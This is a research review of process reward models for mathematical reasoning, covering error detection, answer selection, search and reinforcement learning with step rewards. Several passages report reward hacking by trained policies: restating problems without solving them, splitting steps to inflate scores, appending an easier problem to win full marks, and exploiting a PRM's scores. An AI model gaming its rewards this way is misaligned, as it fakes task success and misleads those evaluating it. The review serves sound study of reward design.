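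Nikulkov looks for errors using changes in the score instead of its level. In one example, *x* + *y* = 3 and *x* is 1 greater than *y*. A solution correctly reaches 2*y* = 2 but then concludes that *y* = 2. The score stays high for the first two steps and drops sharply at the third, which contains the error.

A model with 8 billion parameters, trained on mathematical solutions labeled only by their final answers, reached an average F1 of 44.9. The best competing method trained on outcomes from the same data reached 43.2. A version trained on general preferences between responses reached only 23.7, so the method depends on suitable data. The new model also did much worse on hard problems, with F1 falling from 68.9 on GSM8K to 28.3 on Omni-MATH. Nikulkov considered three ways of measuring the change in score but didn't report a test using the score itself, so the experiment doesn't show whether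 progress works better than value.

### Learning the first error without step labels

Two methods from 2026 aim at correctness itself without using correctness labels. Jia and colleagues start from the principle that a solution is only as good as its weakest step. Their PRM predicts the probability *p*ₜ that a prefix contains an error and combines these into one prediction for the whole solution:

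*p* = Σ *w*ₜ*p*ₜ, with *w*ₜ = exp(*p*ₜ/α) / Σ exp(*p*ⱼ/α)

Prefixes that look wrong get more weight, especially if α is small. Training compares *p* with whether the final answer was wrong. The weighted sum gives every prefix some influence on the loss. Using only the highest *p*ₜ instead turned the PRM into an ORM. The model then made meaningful predictions only for the complete solution, because the last prefix contains everything needed to predict the outcome.

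Jia and colleagues prove that the true prefix labels minimize the expected loss if α is small enough and valid prefixes don't appear too much more often in flawed solutions than in flawless ones. They also report better error detection than earlier PRMs that learned from outcomes. But the proof assumes that each whole solution is labeled correctly, and labels based on the final answer can be wrong, because a solution that makes an error and still reaches the right answer counts as flawless in training. Such solutions make up about half of the right-answer solutions in ProcessBench's hardest subset, so the method could learn to accept their errors.

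Gadetsky and colleagues avoid this problem by ignoring final answers too. For each candidate position of the first error, they insert a plus sign after every earlier step and a minus sign after the step with the error. The position's score is the sum of the log-probabilities that a language model assigns to these signs.

The method scores several solutions together, using the earlier ones as examples for the later ones. A PRM learns to choose error positions that get a high joint score. The team had to correct one flaw in the joint score, which could become very high whenever all solutions had their error at the same position.

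Gadetsky and colleagues trained the PRM on the PRM800K solutions without their labels, starting from a general model with 14 billion parameters. Its F1 scores were 58.3 on GSM8K, 52.6 on MATH, 42.7 on OlympiadBench and 39.8 on Omni-MATH, an average of about 48. The general model averaged about 37 when it judged each solution separately, without the extra training.

On Omni-MATH, the new PRM scores twice the 19.8 that the Qwen team got with Monte Carlo labels and not far below the 44.3 they got with human labels. However, the new PRM is twice as large as the Qwen team's models. It is weaker on GSM8K, where rollouts work best. It also can't learn to detect a kind of mistake that the language model supplying the probabilities doesn't recognize, because nothing else in the training can reveal it. Gadetsky and colleagues accept that their PRM locates errors less accurately than the best supervised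 ones, but argue that a PRM can be useful for selecting answers and for training without locating errors perfectly.

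## Tests of selecting answers and guiding search

Best-of-N tests measure only whether the selected final answer is correct, so a PRM can do well on them without locating errors precisely. Search also aims for a correct final answer, but it relies on the PRM's scores for unfinished solutions.

### Early results with human and automatic labels

In 2023, Lightman and colleagues used a PRM to choose among up to 1,860 solutions per problem. The PRM, which was based on GPT-4 and trained on PRM800K, picked correct answers to 78.2% of the problems in a 500-problem subset of MATH. It beat an ORM and majority voting at every number of solutions, and its lead widened as the number grew. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, the PRM got 72.9% right, the ORM 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

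The two reward models had been trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison with smaller models. They used the large PRM in place of human annotators to label a set of solutions, both step by step and as wholes, and a program to label the same solutions by their final answers. The models trained on step labels selected answers best at every amount of training data. Those trained on the PRM's whole-solution labels also did better than those trained on final-answer labels. Treating flawed solutions with right answers as wrong during training apparently made a reward model better at finding right answers.

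Wang and colleagues then tested rollout labels. On MATH-500, with 256 solutions per problem, Math-Shepherd's PRM beat an ORM by 1.7 to 4.1 points for three large models. It also beat a PRM trained on PRM800K at choosing among a Llama 2 model's solutions. Wang and colleagues attribute this second result to a mismatch between PRM800K's solutions, which came from GPT-4, and the Llama model's, and to their own dataset being four times as large. They concede the mismatch may have made PRM800K unsuitable for the test, so the effect of noise in the rollout labels remains unknown. The result is better evidence for labeling solutions like those the PRM will score than for labeling steps by either correctness or eventual success.

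### The Qwen team's Best-of-8 results

Zhang and colleagues removed some of these differences by labeling the same 860,000 solutions with both rollouts and a judge. For each problem in seven benchmarks, each PRM chose among eight solutions from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model. The second column of figures excludes Minerva Math.

| Method | Average accuracy | Without Minerva Math |
|---|---|---|
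| Monte Carlo labels, 860,000 solutions | 65.9% | 70.0% |
| Language-model judge, same solutions | 65.3% | 69.7% |
| Human labels (PRM800K) | 64.9% | 69.6% |
| Monte Carlo labels (Math-Shepherd) | 64.3% | 68.9% |
| Majority vote | 66.2% | 70.4% |
| At least one right answer among the eight | 74.7% | 78.9% |

The first three rows are in the opposite order on ProcessBench. But more than two-thirds of the gap between Monte Carlo and human labels comes from Minerva Math, and the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data came last in both tests.

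Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to the test. They had people check a random sample of solutions from the same Qwen model that reached the right answer, and found that the share with a flawed step rose with difficulty, from GSM8K to Omni-MATH. A PRM may lose points in Best-of-N for rejecting these solutions, so they call the scores of PRMs that overlook the flaws inflated.

They also argue that developers who optimize for Best-of-N end up with PRMs that score outcomes. Four open PRMs gave their lowest score to the final step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. If solutions are ranked by their lowest step score or by the product of their step scores, that step largely determines which solution is chosen. But a PRM that accurately estimates success values should give the final step the lowest score when the answer is wrong, because the success value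 there is zero. For such a PRM, the pattern is not a sign of decline.

### How to combine the step scores

If each score is the probability that a step is correct given correct steps before it, multiplying the scores gives the probability that the whole solution is correct. A success value already accounts for what may happen in later steps, so multiplying several of them counts the same uncertainty more than once. Suppose one solution has success values of 0.40, 0.50 and 0.95, and another has 0.70, 0.70 and 0.60. Multiplying ranks the second higher, at 0.29 to 0.19, but the first is much more likely to be right, and using only the last value ranks them correctly. The last correctness score is a poor basis for ranking solutions, because a valid final step can follow an earlier mistake.

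Zhang and colleagues report that the last score works better for PRMs trained on rollouts and worse for those trained on human or judge labels, but their detailed results are less clear. The table shows Best-of-8 accuracy under three rules. The two RLHFlow models are open PRMs trained by Math-Shepherd's method.

| PRM | Labels | Last score | Product | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, trained on Math-Shepherd data | Rollouts | 65.4% | 64.3% | 64.9% |
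| Math-Shepherd's own PRM | Rollouts | 64.1% | 64.2% | 64.5% |
| RLHFlow, Mistral data | Rollouts | 63.9% | 64.2% | 63.4% |
| RLHFlow, DeepSeek data | Rollouts | 63.1% | 64.9% | 63.5% |
| Qwen, trained on PRM800K | Human | 64.7% | 64.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen's released 7B PRM | Rollouts and judge | 66.1% | 67.6% | 67.1% |

Only one of the four PRMs trained purely on rollouts did best with the last score. The last score's advantage disappeared when a 72-billion-parameter model wrote the solutions, where it reached 69.3% and the product reached 69.5%. The argument about probabilities is sound, but trained PRMs may not estimate either probability accurately enough for it to matter much.

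### Whether Best-of-N is a fair test

A defender of success values can reply that Best-of-N measures what a value should predict. If the user only needs the answer, a flawed solution with the right answer is a success, and choosing it does not inflate the result.

The reply is strongest on hard problems. Suppose each of eight solutions has a 10% chance of a right answer, and half of the solutions with right answers contain an error, about the share in ProcessBench's hardest subset. A perfect value model selects a right answer whenever there is one, which is 57% of the time. A perfect correctness judge finds a flawless solution 34% of the time and otherwise picks at random among flawed ones, which raises its chance of selecting a right answer to 37%. If each solution has a 50% chance of a right answer, the value model succeeds 99.6% of the time and the correctness judge 93%.

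Real PRMs are far from either ideal, and those that detect errors better can also select answers better. The Qwen team's released 7B PRM is much better than the earlier ones at catching errors in solutions that reach the right answer. It also scored 67.6% in Best-of-N selection, the best result of any PRM its size in the comparison. If high Best-of-N scores came mainly from tolerating such errors, it should have scored lower. It was also trained on more data than the PRMs in the first table, which may account for part of the gain.

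Best-of-N is therefore a fair test of choosing answers, but it provides little evidence about the scores of intermediate steps. An ORM can also choose answers, without scoring steps. With eight solutions, the Qwen team's 72B ORM scored 68.9% and its 72B PRM 69.3%. With 64 solutions and a different set of six benchmarks, the ORM scored 60.5% and the PRM 59.2%.

A newer experiment by Gan and colleagues found a larger reversal. They compared a PRM trained on human labels with an outcome-supervised value model (OVM), which learns to predict the final outcome from every step. They tested both on MATH-500 with solutions from six models, averaging over 8 to 128 solutions per problem. The OVM reached 73.9% and the human-label PRM 69.1%, but on ProcessBench the human-label PRM scored higher, 56.6 to 37.6.

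The selection test favored the OVM in two ways. The human-label PRM learned from only a fifth of PRM800K, and Gan and colleagues ranked solutions by the score of the last step, which suits estimates of eventual success. Ranking by the last step may have hurt the human-label PRM especially on solutions from a DeepSeek reasoning model, where it reached 46.0%, less than the 51.6% from taking a single solution, while the OVM reached 62.4%. PRM800K's labels stop at the first error, so they provide no training for the later steps of a flawed solution, including the last one.

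### Beam search with process advantage verifiers

Setlur and colleagues tested progress in beam search with Gemma models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, fine-tuned on MATH. For each partial solution in the beam, the program sampled three next steps. It ranked all the candidates by the effective reward, which is the success value plus weighted progress under a prover. The prover was the base policy with four tries. The program then used the learned success value to choose among the completed solutions.

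With the same computing budget, this search was 8% to 10% more accurate than sampling complete solutions and reranking them with an ORM. Part of the gain didn't require search, because for the 9B model, reranking 128 complete solutions with the effective reward was 4% more accurate than reranking them with the ORM.

The paper also expresses the gains as savings in compute, with figures that depend on the comparison:

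- To match the accuracy of an ORM choosing among 128 solutions, beam search with the effective reward needed a tenth of the compute for the 2B and 9B models and a fifth for the 27B model. These figures include the cost of the extra candidate steps.
- Compared with beam search that ranked steps by success value alone, the saving was a factor of eight.
- The abstract gives a saving of 1.5 to 5 times over ORM reranking. This appears to be the same comparison as the first, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

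The comparison with value-only search is the most informative for the dispute. A Best-of-4 prover ranks the next steps from a single prefix in the same order as the base policy does, so the advantage over value-only search must come from comparing steps across prefixes. Consistent with this, search with the effective reward produced at least one right answer more often than value-only search did. The base policy's own progress was also enough to improve on success values alone, at weights between 0.2 and 0.6.

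Prover strength mattered, as the theory predicts. For the 2B model, a prover with four tries worked better than one with two or 32 at every beam size. Setlur and colleagues then used the three Gemma models as provers for one another, with a beam of 16. The 9B prover worked best for the 2B model, and the 27B prover worked best for the 9B model. But for the 27B model, the 9B prover worked better than the 27B one.

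Setlur and colleagues suggest that the weaker prover's distinctions between the 27B model's steps complemented that model's own values. The 27B prover was the base policy itself, so the result shows that progress measured under a weaker prover can be more useful than progress measured under the base policy. Stronger provers can help too, since the 27B model with four tries worked well as the prover in the comparison with ORM reranking. A simpler possible explanation for the 9B prover's lead is that every verifier was a fine-tuned 9B model, which may predict the success of another 9B model more easily than that of a 27B model.

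### When search fails to beat selection

Later studies mostly compare success values with correctness and leave out the effective reward. Several first examine whether search is worth the extra computation. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) tested the Qwen team's 7B mathematics model and released 7B PRM on 23 problem sets. Accuracy was 72.7% for best-of-8 using the PRM's score for the last step, 71.9% for the best beam search and 71.2% for Monte Carlo tree search. The differences were not statistically significant, but the searches generated many more tokens. The eight solutions included a correct answer 79.8% of the time, so the PRM sometimes failed to select one when it was available.

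Cinquin and colleagues blame unreliable scores early in a solution. The correlation between the PRM's score and a right answer was about 0.5 near the end and 0.37 ten steps earlier. The decline alone is weak evidence, because even exact success values predict the outcome less well earlier in a solution. Exact correctness scores would also predict little early on, since most solutions begin with valid steps. The 0.5 is stronger evidence of unreliable scores, because an accurate value model should predict the outcome almost perfectly once the answer is written. Best-of-N uses only the scores for complete solutions, while beam search also relies on the less predictive early ones.

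Searching more widely can make the problem worse. According to *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026), the solutions that beam search keeps have systematically inflated scores, because selecting for high scores also selects for errors that raise them. Suppose a score's random error has a standard deviation of 0.1. Among four equally good candidates, the highest score is too high by 0.10 on average, and among 16 by 0.18. A wider search also gives more bad steps a chance to outscore a good one. Ranking by progress alone would be even riskier, because progress combines the errors of two estimates.

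Zhang and colleagues defend the correctness view but recommend success values for search. They tested a greedy search that samples eight next steps and keeps the highest-scoring one. With their 72B PRM, the search averaged 66.6%, compared with 66.5% for Best-of-8 with their ORM. They explain that the step most likely to be correct may not lead to the right answer, and suggest combining correctness with success values.

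### Success values against correctness in search

Gan and colleagues compared both targets, along with their own score, which estimates whether the solution so far is valid and allows for repairs. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote the solutions. The program kept four partial solutions and sampled 12 continuations of each. All the PRMs had 4 billion parameters except the Qwen team's, which had 7 billion. Gaokao is a set of Chinese university entrance exam problems.

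| Score | MATH-500 | Gaokao |
|---|---|---|
| Human-label PRM | 61.4% | 52.7% |
| Success value (OVM) | 74.9% | 63.0% |
| Qwen team's released PRM | 75.8% | 59.3% |
| Conditional reward model, with added outcome labels | 69.9% | 56.8% |
| Current validity, with repairs | 79.8% | 67.9% |

The success value easily beat the human-label PRM. Search with that PRM did worse on MATH-500 than the 65.8% that Gan and colleagues report for single solutions. But this doesn't rule out correctness as a target for search. The Qwen team's PRM, which was trained on far more step labels, roughly matched the OVM on MATH-500, and the score that performed best in the table estimates validity. Gan and colleagues trained their PRM on both human step labels and final outcomes. In a test with eight continuations, accuracy averaged 72.2% over the two benchmarks with both kinds of label, 69.5% with outcomes alone and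 59.7% with step labels alone. When they removed the possibility of repair, it fell to 68.9%. Search benefits from a score that can rise again after a mistake, because the program has to decide whether to continue from the current partial solution.

*Linking Process to Outcome* (2025), which introduces the conditional reward model, points out that beam search ranks both different next steps from the same prefix and entirely separate solutions. The model's score is meant to be a probability with the same meaning in both cases, and it gave the best beam search results in most of the paper's own tests. In Gan and colleagues' version, however, the score can't recover after an error, which may explain part of its weaker result in the table.

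### Search with reasoning models

Step scores are hard to apply to reasoning models, whose solutions are very long and have no obvious division into steps. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) therefore trained a value model on whole solutions cut at random points. For each of 45,000 problems, DeepSeek models of four sizes wrote 14 solutions, and a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model continued each one from four random points. The value model learned to predict, from every token after those points, whether the answer would be right, wrong or missing because the solution ran out of space. The search used the value model to score blocks of 4,096 tokens and chose the final answer by a vote weighted by its scores.

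They tested it on four high-school competitions. The same 1.5B model generated the solutions in each test, with a budget of 256 generations per problem. The table compares guided search with a weighted vote among independent solutions.

| Scoring model | Weighted vote, no search | Guided search |
|---|---|---|
| New value model, 1.5B | 43.2% | 45.7% |
| Preference model, same data, 1.5B | 40.6% | 42.3% |
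| Math-Shepherd PRM, 7B | 41.2% | 41.6% |
| Qwen team's released PRM, 7B | 39.8% | 40.2% |

Ordinary majority voting reached 39.7%, so more of the new model's advantage came from weighting the votes than from guiding the search. The two older PRMs gained almost nothing from search. Math-Shepherd's PRM, which estimates success, did slightly better than the Qwen team's, but the difference is about as large as the reported uncertainty.

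The value model's lead over these PRMs is weak evidence about the choice of target, because the value model was trained on DeepSeek solutions, with rollouts by the model it guided, while the older PRMs were trained on short solutions by other models. The preference model is a fairer comparison because it was trained on the same data as the value model, but to rank complete responses. Search guided by it was 3.4 points less accurate than search guided by the value model. This supports training directly on the chance of success, although it doesn't test correctness labels.

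Success values can penalize reasoning that goes in circles, which is a clear advantage in this setting. Wang, Zhou and colleagues count an unfinished solution as a failure, so their value model can learn to give such reasoning a low score. A pure correctness score would not steer the search away from it, because every step may be valid.

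## Tests of training by reinforcement learning

Training that raises the share of right answers can also make the reasoning behind them better or worse, so accuracy alone does not measure its full effect.

### Right answers and sound reasoning

Uesato and colleagues measured both in 2022 with a 70-billion-parameter model and the grade-school problems of GSM8K. They trained the model in rounds. In each round the model generated solutions, a rule picked out the best ones, and the model learned to imitate them. There were three rules:

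- Final answer: sample 96 solutions and keep those with the right answer, or one of them at random.
- ORM: sample 96 solutions and keep the one with the highest ORM score.
- PRM: sample 96 candidates for the next step, keep the one with the highest PRM score, and continue from there.

Some runs started from a model given only five worked examples in its prompt, and others from a model first trained to imitate GSM8K's human-written solutions. After training, each model wrote 96 solutions per test problem, and a majority vote or a vote weighted by a reward model picked the answer. Reasoning error is the share of solutions with the right answer in which human raters found a wrong step.

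| Starting model | Training rule | Vote | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Final answer | Majority | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | None | Majority | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Human solutions | Final answer | Majority | 20.2% | 12.1% |
| Prompted | Final answer | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Prompted | ORM | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human solutions | Final answer | ORM | 14.2% | 3.7% |
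| Human solutions | ORM | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human solutions | PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The first two rows have similar final-answer errors, although training on answers needs only a few tokens of labels per problem and imitation needs hundreds. Their reasoning errors differ widely. Uesato and colleagues summarize the difference as 12.4% for the best model trained directly on answers and 3.8% for the best process-based one, but this comparison holds only for answer-trained models that started from a prompt. A model that started from human solutions and then trained on answers reached 3.7% with the ORM's vote, so much of the gap comes from the starting model and the vote.

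The two prompted models with an ORM vote give a cleaner comparison, because they differ only in the training rule. Replacing the answer check with the ORM cut reasoning error from 12.4% to 5.5%. These figures average over two raters who often disagreed. If either rater's objection counts as an error, the rate falls from 22.8% to 8.4%. If both must object, it rises slightly, from 2.1% to 2.6%. The improvement therefore lies mostly in steps that one rater accepted and the other didn't. One answer-trained model wrote that a man "goes out 6 face masks every day" on the way to a correct total of 12. Raters could easily disagree about such a line, because the arithmetic is right but the wording makes no sense.

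Human step labels gave no clear advantage over outcome labels in this experiment. When the trained models wrote one solution per problem, final-answer error was 34.4% after PRM training, 31.2% after ORM training and 35.0% after training on answers. However, the PRM had learned from only 1,560 labeled solutions.

### How an outcome reward model came to check steps

Uesato and colleagues found that the ORM's predictions after each step agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels, the kind it had trained on, only 77% of the time. They suspect that recognizing a valid step is easier for the model than working out the final answer internally and comparing. If so, training on the ORM's scores amounts to training on approximate step labels, which would explain the ORM's success.

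Any good estimate of success should show some of this agreement. If a solution is sound for three steps and fails at the fourth, its outcome label is "incorrect" from the first step, but the first three steps give no sign of the error. An accurate estimator will often give those steps high scores, which matches the human labels. This can't be the whole explanation, because Uesato and colleagues found similar results for the last step alone.

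They warn that the finding may be specific to this kind of problem. In GSM8K, wrong steps rarely lead to right answers, so outcome labels and step labels carry much the same information. Faulty solutions to olympiad problems often reach the right answer, so an ORM would learn from labels that often mark wrong steps as correct.

### Rewarding the chance of success after every step

Wang and colleagues trained a policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. Math-Shepherd's PRM, trained on hard rollout labels, gave a reward at the end of each step. For comparison, they also ran PPO with a single reward from an ORM at the end of the solution.

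With step rewards, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model improved from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. With the ORM, it reached 81.8% and 31.3%. A Llama 2 model of the same size scored 2.4 points higher on GSM8K and 0.8 points higher on MATH with step rewards than with the ORM. Both rewards came from learned models, so the experiment doesn't compare step rewards with rewards from a program that checks the answer.

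Adding up success values can encourage padding, but a limit of 512 tokens left the models little room for it here. Before training, using the PRM to choose among the Mistral model's solutions on MATH-500 beat a majority vote by 2.2 points, but after training it did worse than the vote by 1.2 points. Wang and colleagues think the PRM had become too weak to judge the improved policy. The policy might instead have learned to write wrong solutions that this PRM scores highly. The first explanation fits the evidence better, because the ORM also fell behind the majority vote even though it was not used in training.

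### Training with process advantage verifiers

According to Setlur and colleagues, earlier attempts to train with automatically labeled PRMs had gained only 1% to 2% over ORMs. They tested whether progress under a separate prover does better. They used Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters that had already learned from their own correct solutions to MATH problems, and gave each step the effective reward, which adds the prover's progress to the outcome.

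Accuracy rose from this starting point by 11% for the 2B model and 15% for the 9B model, and both finished more than 7% above models trained on the outcome alone. They also reached those models' accuracy in about a sixth of the training iterations. The weight on progress needed little tuning, since most values between 0.5 and 6 helped to some degree.

The saving in iterations doesn't include the computation needed to train the verifier. A full run for the 2B model takes 10,000 iterations with 32 solutions each, or 320,000 solutions. Labeling the data for the process advantage verifiers took 20 rollouts from each of more than 300,000 prefixes, or at least six million rollouts for each base policy. For a single training run, this sampling would probably take more computation than the faster training saves, although a verifier can be reused for several runs.

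The gain in variety may matter more than the gain in speed. Pass@*N* is the chance that at least one of *N* sampled solutions is right. For the 2B model, training with progress rewards raised Pass@*N* by more than 7% over outcome training at every *N* up to 128. With 64 or more samples, the outcome-trained model solved fewer problems than it had before reinforcement learning, perhaps because its solutions had become too alike. Setlur and colleagues also tested the models on problems that the original model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. With only 16 or 32 samples, the progress-trained model solved considerably more of these than the outcome-trained one.

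Their explanation is that an outcome reward lowers the probability of every step in a failed solution, while a progress reward can still raise the probability of a good opening step. The policy may later find a way to finish from there.

### The model that learned to rephrase

Setlur and colleagues then replaced the prover's progress with its success value. The policy learned to begin every answer with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". In one example, the task was to evaluate *x*² + *y*² − *z*² + 2*xy* for *x* = −3, *y* = 5 and *z* = −4. The policy restated the task, wrote that it would plug in the values, and gave −2 without any calculation. The correct answer is −12.

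With a strong prover, a restatement earns almost the full reward for value but no reward for progress. The right answer would earn more, but the policy kept producing restatements. Similar behavior appeared in several training runs.

Rewards for eventual success and for progress differ only by a baseline, but the baseline matters in practice because training uses a limited sample of steps. When almost any step earns a large positive reward, training tends to reinforce whatever the policy happens to write, unless the algorithm subtracts an accurate baseline. A progress reward already includes that subtraction.

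### Most steps change the chance of success very little

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari et al., 2025) measured how much progress individual steps make in solutions to MATH problems by sampling rollouts before and after each step. For both models tested, with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters, most steps changed the chance of success little or not at all.

In one example, (2 − 7*i*)(*a* + *bi*) is purely imaginary and the task is to find *a*/*b*. Starting from the problem alone, the model succeeds 40% of the time. The first step, "We can expand the left-hand side to get", leaves the success rate at 40%. The second step, the expansion itself, raises it to 100%, where it stays for the remaining three steps. A correctness reward would treat all five steps alike because they are all valid, while a progress reward would credit only the second.

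Progress rewards are therefore sparser than they look. A PRM can score every step, but only a few of the scores carry useful information, and noise in the others can obscure it. With nine rollouts per prefix, the measured progress of the introductory line would have a standard error of about 0.23, even though its true progress is zero. A step with zero progress can also be necessary. The last three steps of the example get the same score as padding, but the solution needs them to reach its answer.

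VinePPO uses these measurements to improve training without adding a step reward. The only reward comes from a program that checks the final answer. Ordinary PPO estimates each state's value with a second neural network, which Kazemnejad and colleagues replaced with nine rollouts from each step. The table shows accuracy after training.

| Model and test | GRPO | PPO | VinePPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1B, GSM8K | 44.6% | 50.1% | 53.4% |
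| 1.1B, MATH | 17.8% | 18.1% | 23.0% |
| 7B, GSM8K | 74.8% | 78.9% | 80.1% |
| 7B, MATH | 36.4% | 42.8% | 46.0% |

PPO's value network was poor at comparing steps. For most of training, its accuracy at picking the best of five possible next steps was close to chance. VinePPO's estimates were better but needed extra rollouts, so its iterations took up to five times as long for the small model and twice as long for the large one. It still matched PPO's best accuracy on MATH in a third of the time for the small model and two-thirds for the large one.

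VinePPO credits each step with the base policy's own progress, which leaves the average update unchanged. Its gains over PPO must therefore come from more accurate estimates rather than a different goal. Developers can use this method to assign finer credit to steps without a PRM, which the policy might learn to exploit.

### The step rewards already inside GRPO

GRPO compares several solutions to the same problem and gives every token in a solution the same credit, which is the solution's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. When several solutions begin with the same step, that step receives credit from all of them, and the combined credit acts like a step reward even though GRPO doesn't score steps separately.

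Suppose GRPO samples eight solutions to the shirt problem. Four begin with the same line about the discount, and three of those end in the right answer. The other four share a different first line, and one of them is right. The group's average reward is 0.5 and its standard deviation is also 0.5, so a right solution gets a credit of +1 and a wrong one −1. The discount line's average credit is (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = +0.5, and the other line's is −0.5. In general, the average credit of a shared step is

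(share of right answers among solutions containing the step − share in the whole group) / standard deviation

The first share is a Monte Carlo estimate of the success value after the step, and the second estimates the value at the start of the problem. GRPO therefore rewards a step for the progress made since the start, without using a PRM.

After the solutions diverge, each step belongs to only one of them, so its credit is estimated from a single outcome. This estimate is right on average over many samples, but very rough. Kazemnejad and colleagues compared GRPO's baseline, the group average, with the true value at each step and found a typical error of 0.15, against 0.11 for PPO's value network and 0.03 for VinePPO's rollouts.

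A PRM that estimates the base policy's own success can therefore only reduce the noise in GRPO's credit assignment. A PRM that estimates correctness, or progress under a different prover, changes what the policy learns.

### Four ways to use step verdicts

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, trained a PRM for step correctness and tried it as a reward in GRPO. To label the training data, a 32-billion-parameter model checked each solution 16 times without access to the right answer, and a majority vote decided each step. The 14-billion-parameter PRM learned to explain its judgment of every step and then give a verdict on the whole solution. The policy was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model. Rahman and colleagues compared four rewards:

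- Final verdict: 1 if the PRM accepts the whole solution and 0 if not. Steps have no separate influence.
- Step average: 60% of the reward is the final verdict and 40% is the share of steps judged correct.
- Selective advantage: the reward is the final verdict, but correct steps in below-average solutions and wrong steps in above-average ones get no credit.
- Global step reward: 80% of the credit comes from the final verdict and 20% from the verdicts on the current and later steps.

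In the shirt example, selective advantage would give the false subtraction zero credit while still rewarding the other three steps.

Selective advantage averaged 44.0% across MATH-500 and two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students. The final verdict and the global step reward both reached about 41%, and the step average came last. Training on a check against the true answers gave 38%. Selective advantage's three-point lead is less secure than it seems, because each AIME has only 30 problems, so one problem moves the average by 1.1 points. In the paper's main results, where the model gives its single most likely answer, the final verdict averages 45.1% on the same three tests.

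Rewarding the average of step scores failed because the policy learned to exploit it by splitting its steps, as the padding argument suggests. Suppose one of four steps is wrong, so 75% are correct. If the policy splits each correct step into three, nine of the ten steps are correct, or 90%, although the mistake is still there. Rahman and colleagues call this step inflation. In one case, a problem that took 19 steps early in training took 39 later, with simple additions spread over several lines.

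The other step-based rewards had similar weaknesses when nothing penalized the number of steps. Solutions also grew longer under selective advantage, until the PRM could no longer judge them well and marked few steps as wrong. The global step reward had the opposite effect, and the policy soon put everything into one step. This reward divided each step's reward by the number of steps, so ten correct steps earned 0.1 each, while a solution written as a single block could earn 1.

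At first, the policy exploited even the final verdict by answering the problem badly and then appending a different problem that it could solve. The PRM gave these responses full marks, and accuracy on the tests fell to nearly zero. Rahman and colleagues stopped this by requiring exactly one answer and no text after it.

### Step rewards when a program can check the answer

ScalePRM's most striking result is that training on the PRM's final verdict led to a higher average accuracy on six mathematics tests (47.4%) than training on a check against the true answers (43.9%). The PRM may have helped by rejecting solutions that reached the right answer through faulty steps. But it also transferred the judgment of a larger model, which an answer check can't do. The PRM's explanations seem to have been essential, since training with a PRM that gave step verdicts without them led to an accuracy of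 only 44.1%.

Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, found the opposite when PRM scores replaced the answer check. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH with the Qwen team's released PRM. Averaged over six tests, the results were:

| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer check only (GRPO) | 24.8% |
| Product of PRM step scores only | 10.0% |
| PRM scores credited step by step only | 21.7% |
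| VeriGate | 27.8% |

A further test shows that the policy trained on the product had learned to exploit its PRM. On a set of hard problems, that PRM gave the policy's solutions an average score of 0.51, while Math-Shepherd's PRM gave them 0.03. The same two PRMs gave VeriGate's solutions 0.20 and 0.14, respectively. Both policies answered fewer than 2% of these problems correctly. The damage depended on the policy. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the product scored only about one point lower than with GRPO.

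VeriGate is identical to GRPO except when every attempt at a problem fails. GRPO learns nothing from these problems, which made up 45.6% of MATH for the smaller model before training. For them, VeriGate uses the PRM, and each step's credit is the sum of the PRM's scores for that step and all later ones, compared with the group's average.

Agrawal and colleagues report relative gains, averaged over the tests, of about 20% for the small model and 12% for the 7B one, or 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points. About 70% of the small model's gain comes from a single test. Dr. GRPO, a revised version of GRPO that uses no PRM, reached 26.6%, so the evidence that the gate works as a safeguard is stronger than the evidence that the PRM helps.

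Agrawal and colleagues prove that the policy gains nothing by raising or rescaling all these sums for a problem in the same way, but the proof doesn't cover the length of solutions. Suppose one solution has two steps, another has six, and every step scores 0.5. The sums are 1.0 and 0.5 for the short solution and run from 3.0 down to 0.5 for the long one, with an average of 1.5 across all eight steps. The first three steps of the long solution then get positive credit and both steps of the short one get negative credit, although the PRM rated every step equally. The gate limits this incentive to write longer solutions to problems that the policy can't yet solve.

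*SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also gives priority to the answer check, but it uses step information both before and after the policy can solve a problem. In the first stage, hard problems come with a chain of sub-questions whose answers a program can check. Each sub-answer counts only if all earlier ones are right. With four sub-questions, a model that gets the first three right and then fails receives a reward of 0.375 instead of zero.

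The second stage rewards only solutions with a correct final answer. A language model labels each step as useful, mechanical, redundant, a reversion or an error. The reward is the share of useful steps, minus penalties for the other four kinds and for length. This differs from step correctness because a valid but mechanical step lowers the reward. If the language model labels the repair in the shirt example a reversion, the repair also lowers the reward.

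The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on two problem sets. Accuracy is the average over four mathematics and science tests, and a separate judge measured the share of useful steps.

| Training problems | Method | Accuracy | Useful steps | Tokens per solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO-Math | GRPO | 55.8% | 56.8% | 6,936 |
| DAPO-Math | Sub-questions | 65.9% | 60.7% | 6,948 |
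| DAPO-Math | Sub-questions, then step labels | 66.4% | 64.5% | 5,815 |
| Big-Math | GRPO | 53.6% | 59.7% | 8,228 |
| Big-Math | Sub-questions | 62.4% | 61.9% | 6,245 |
| Big-Math | Sub-questions, then step labels | 64.8% | 66.5% | 5,994 |

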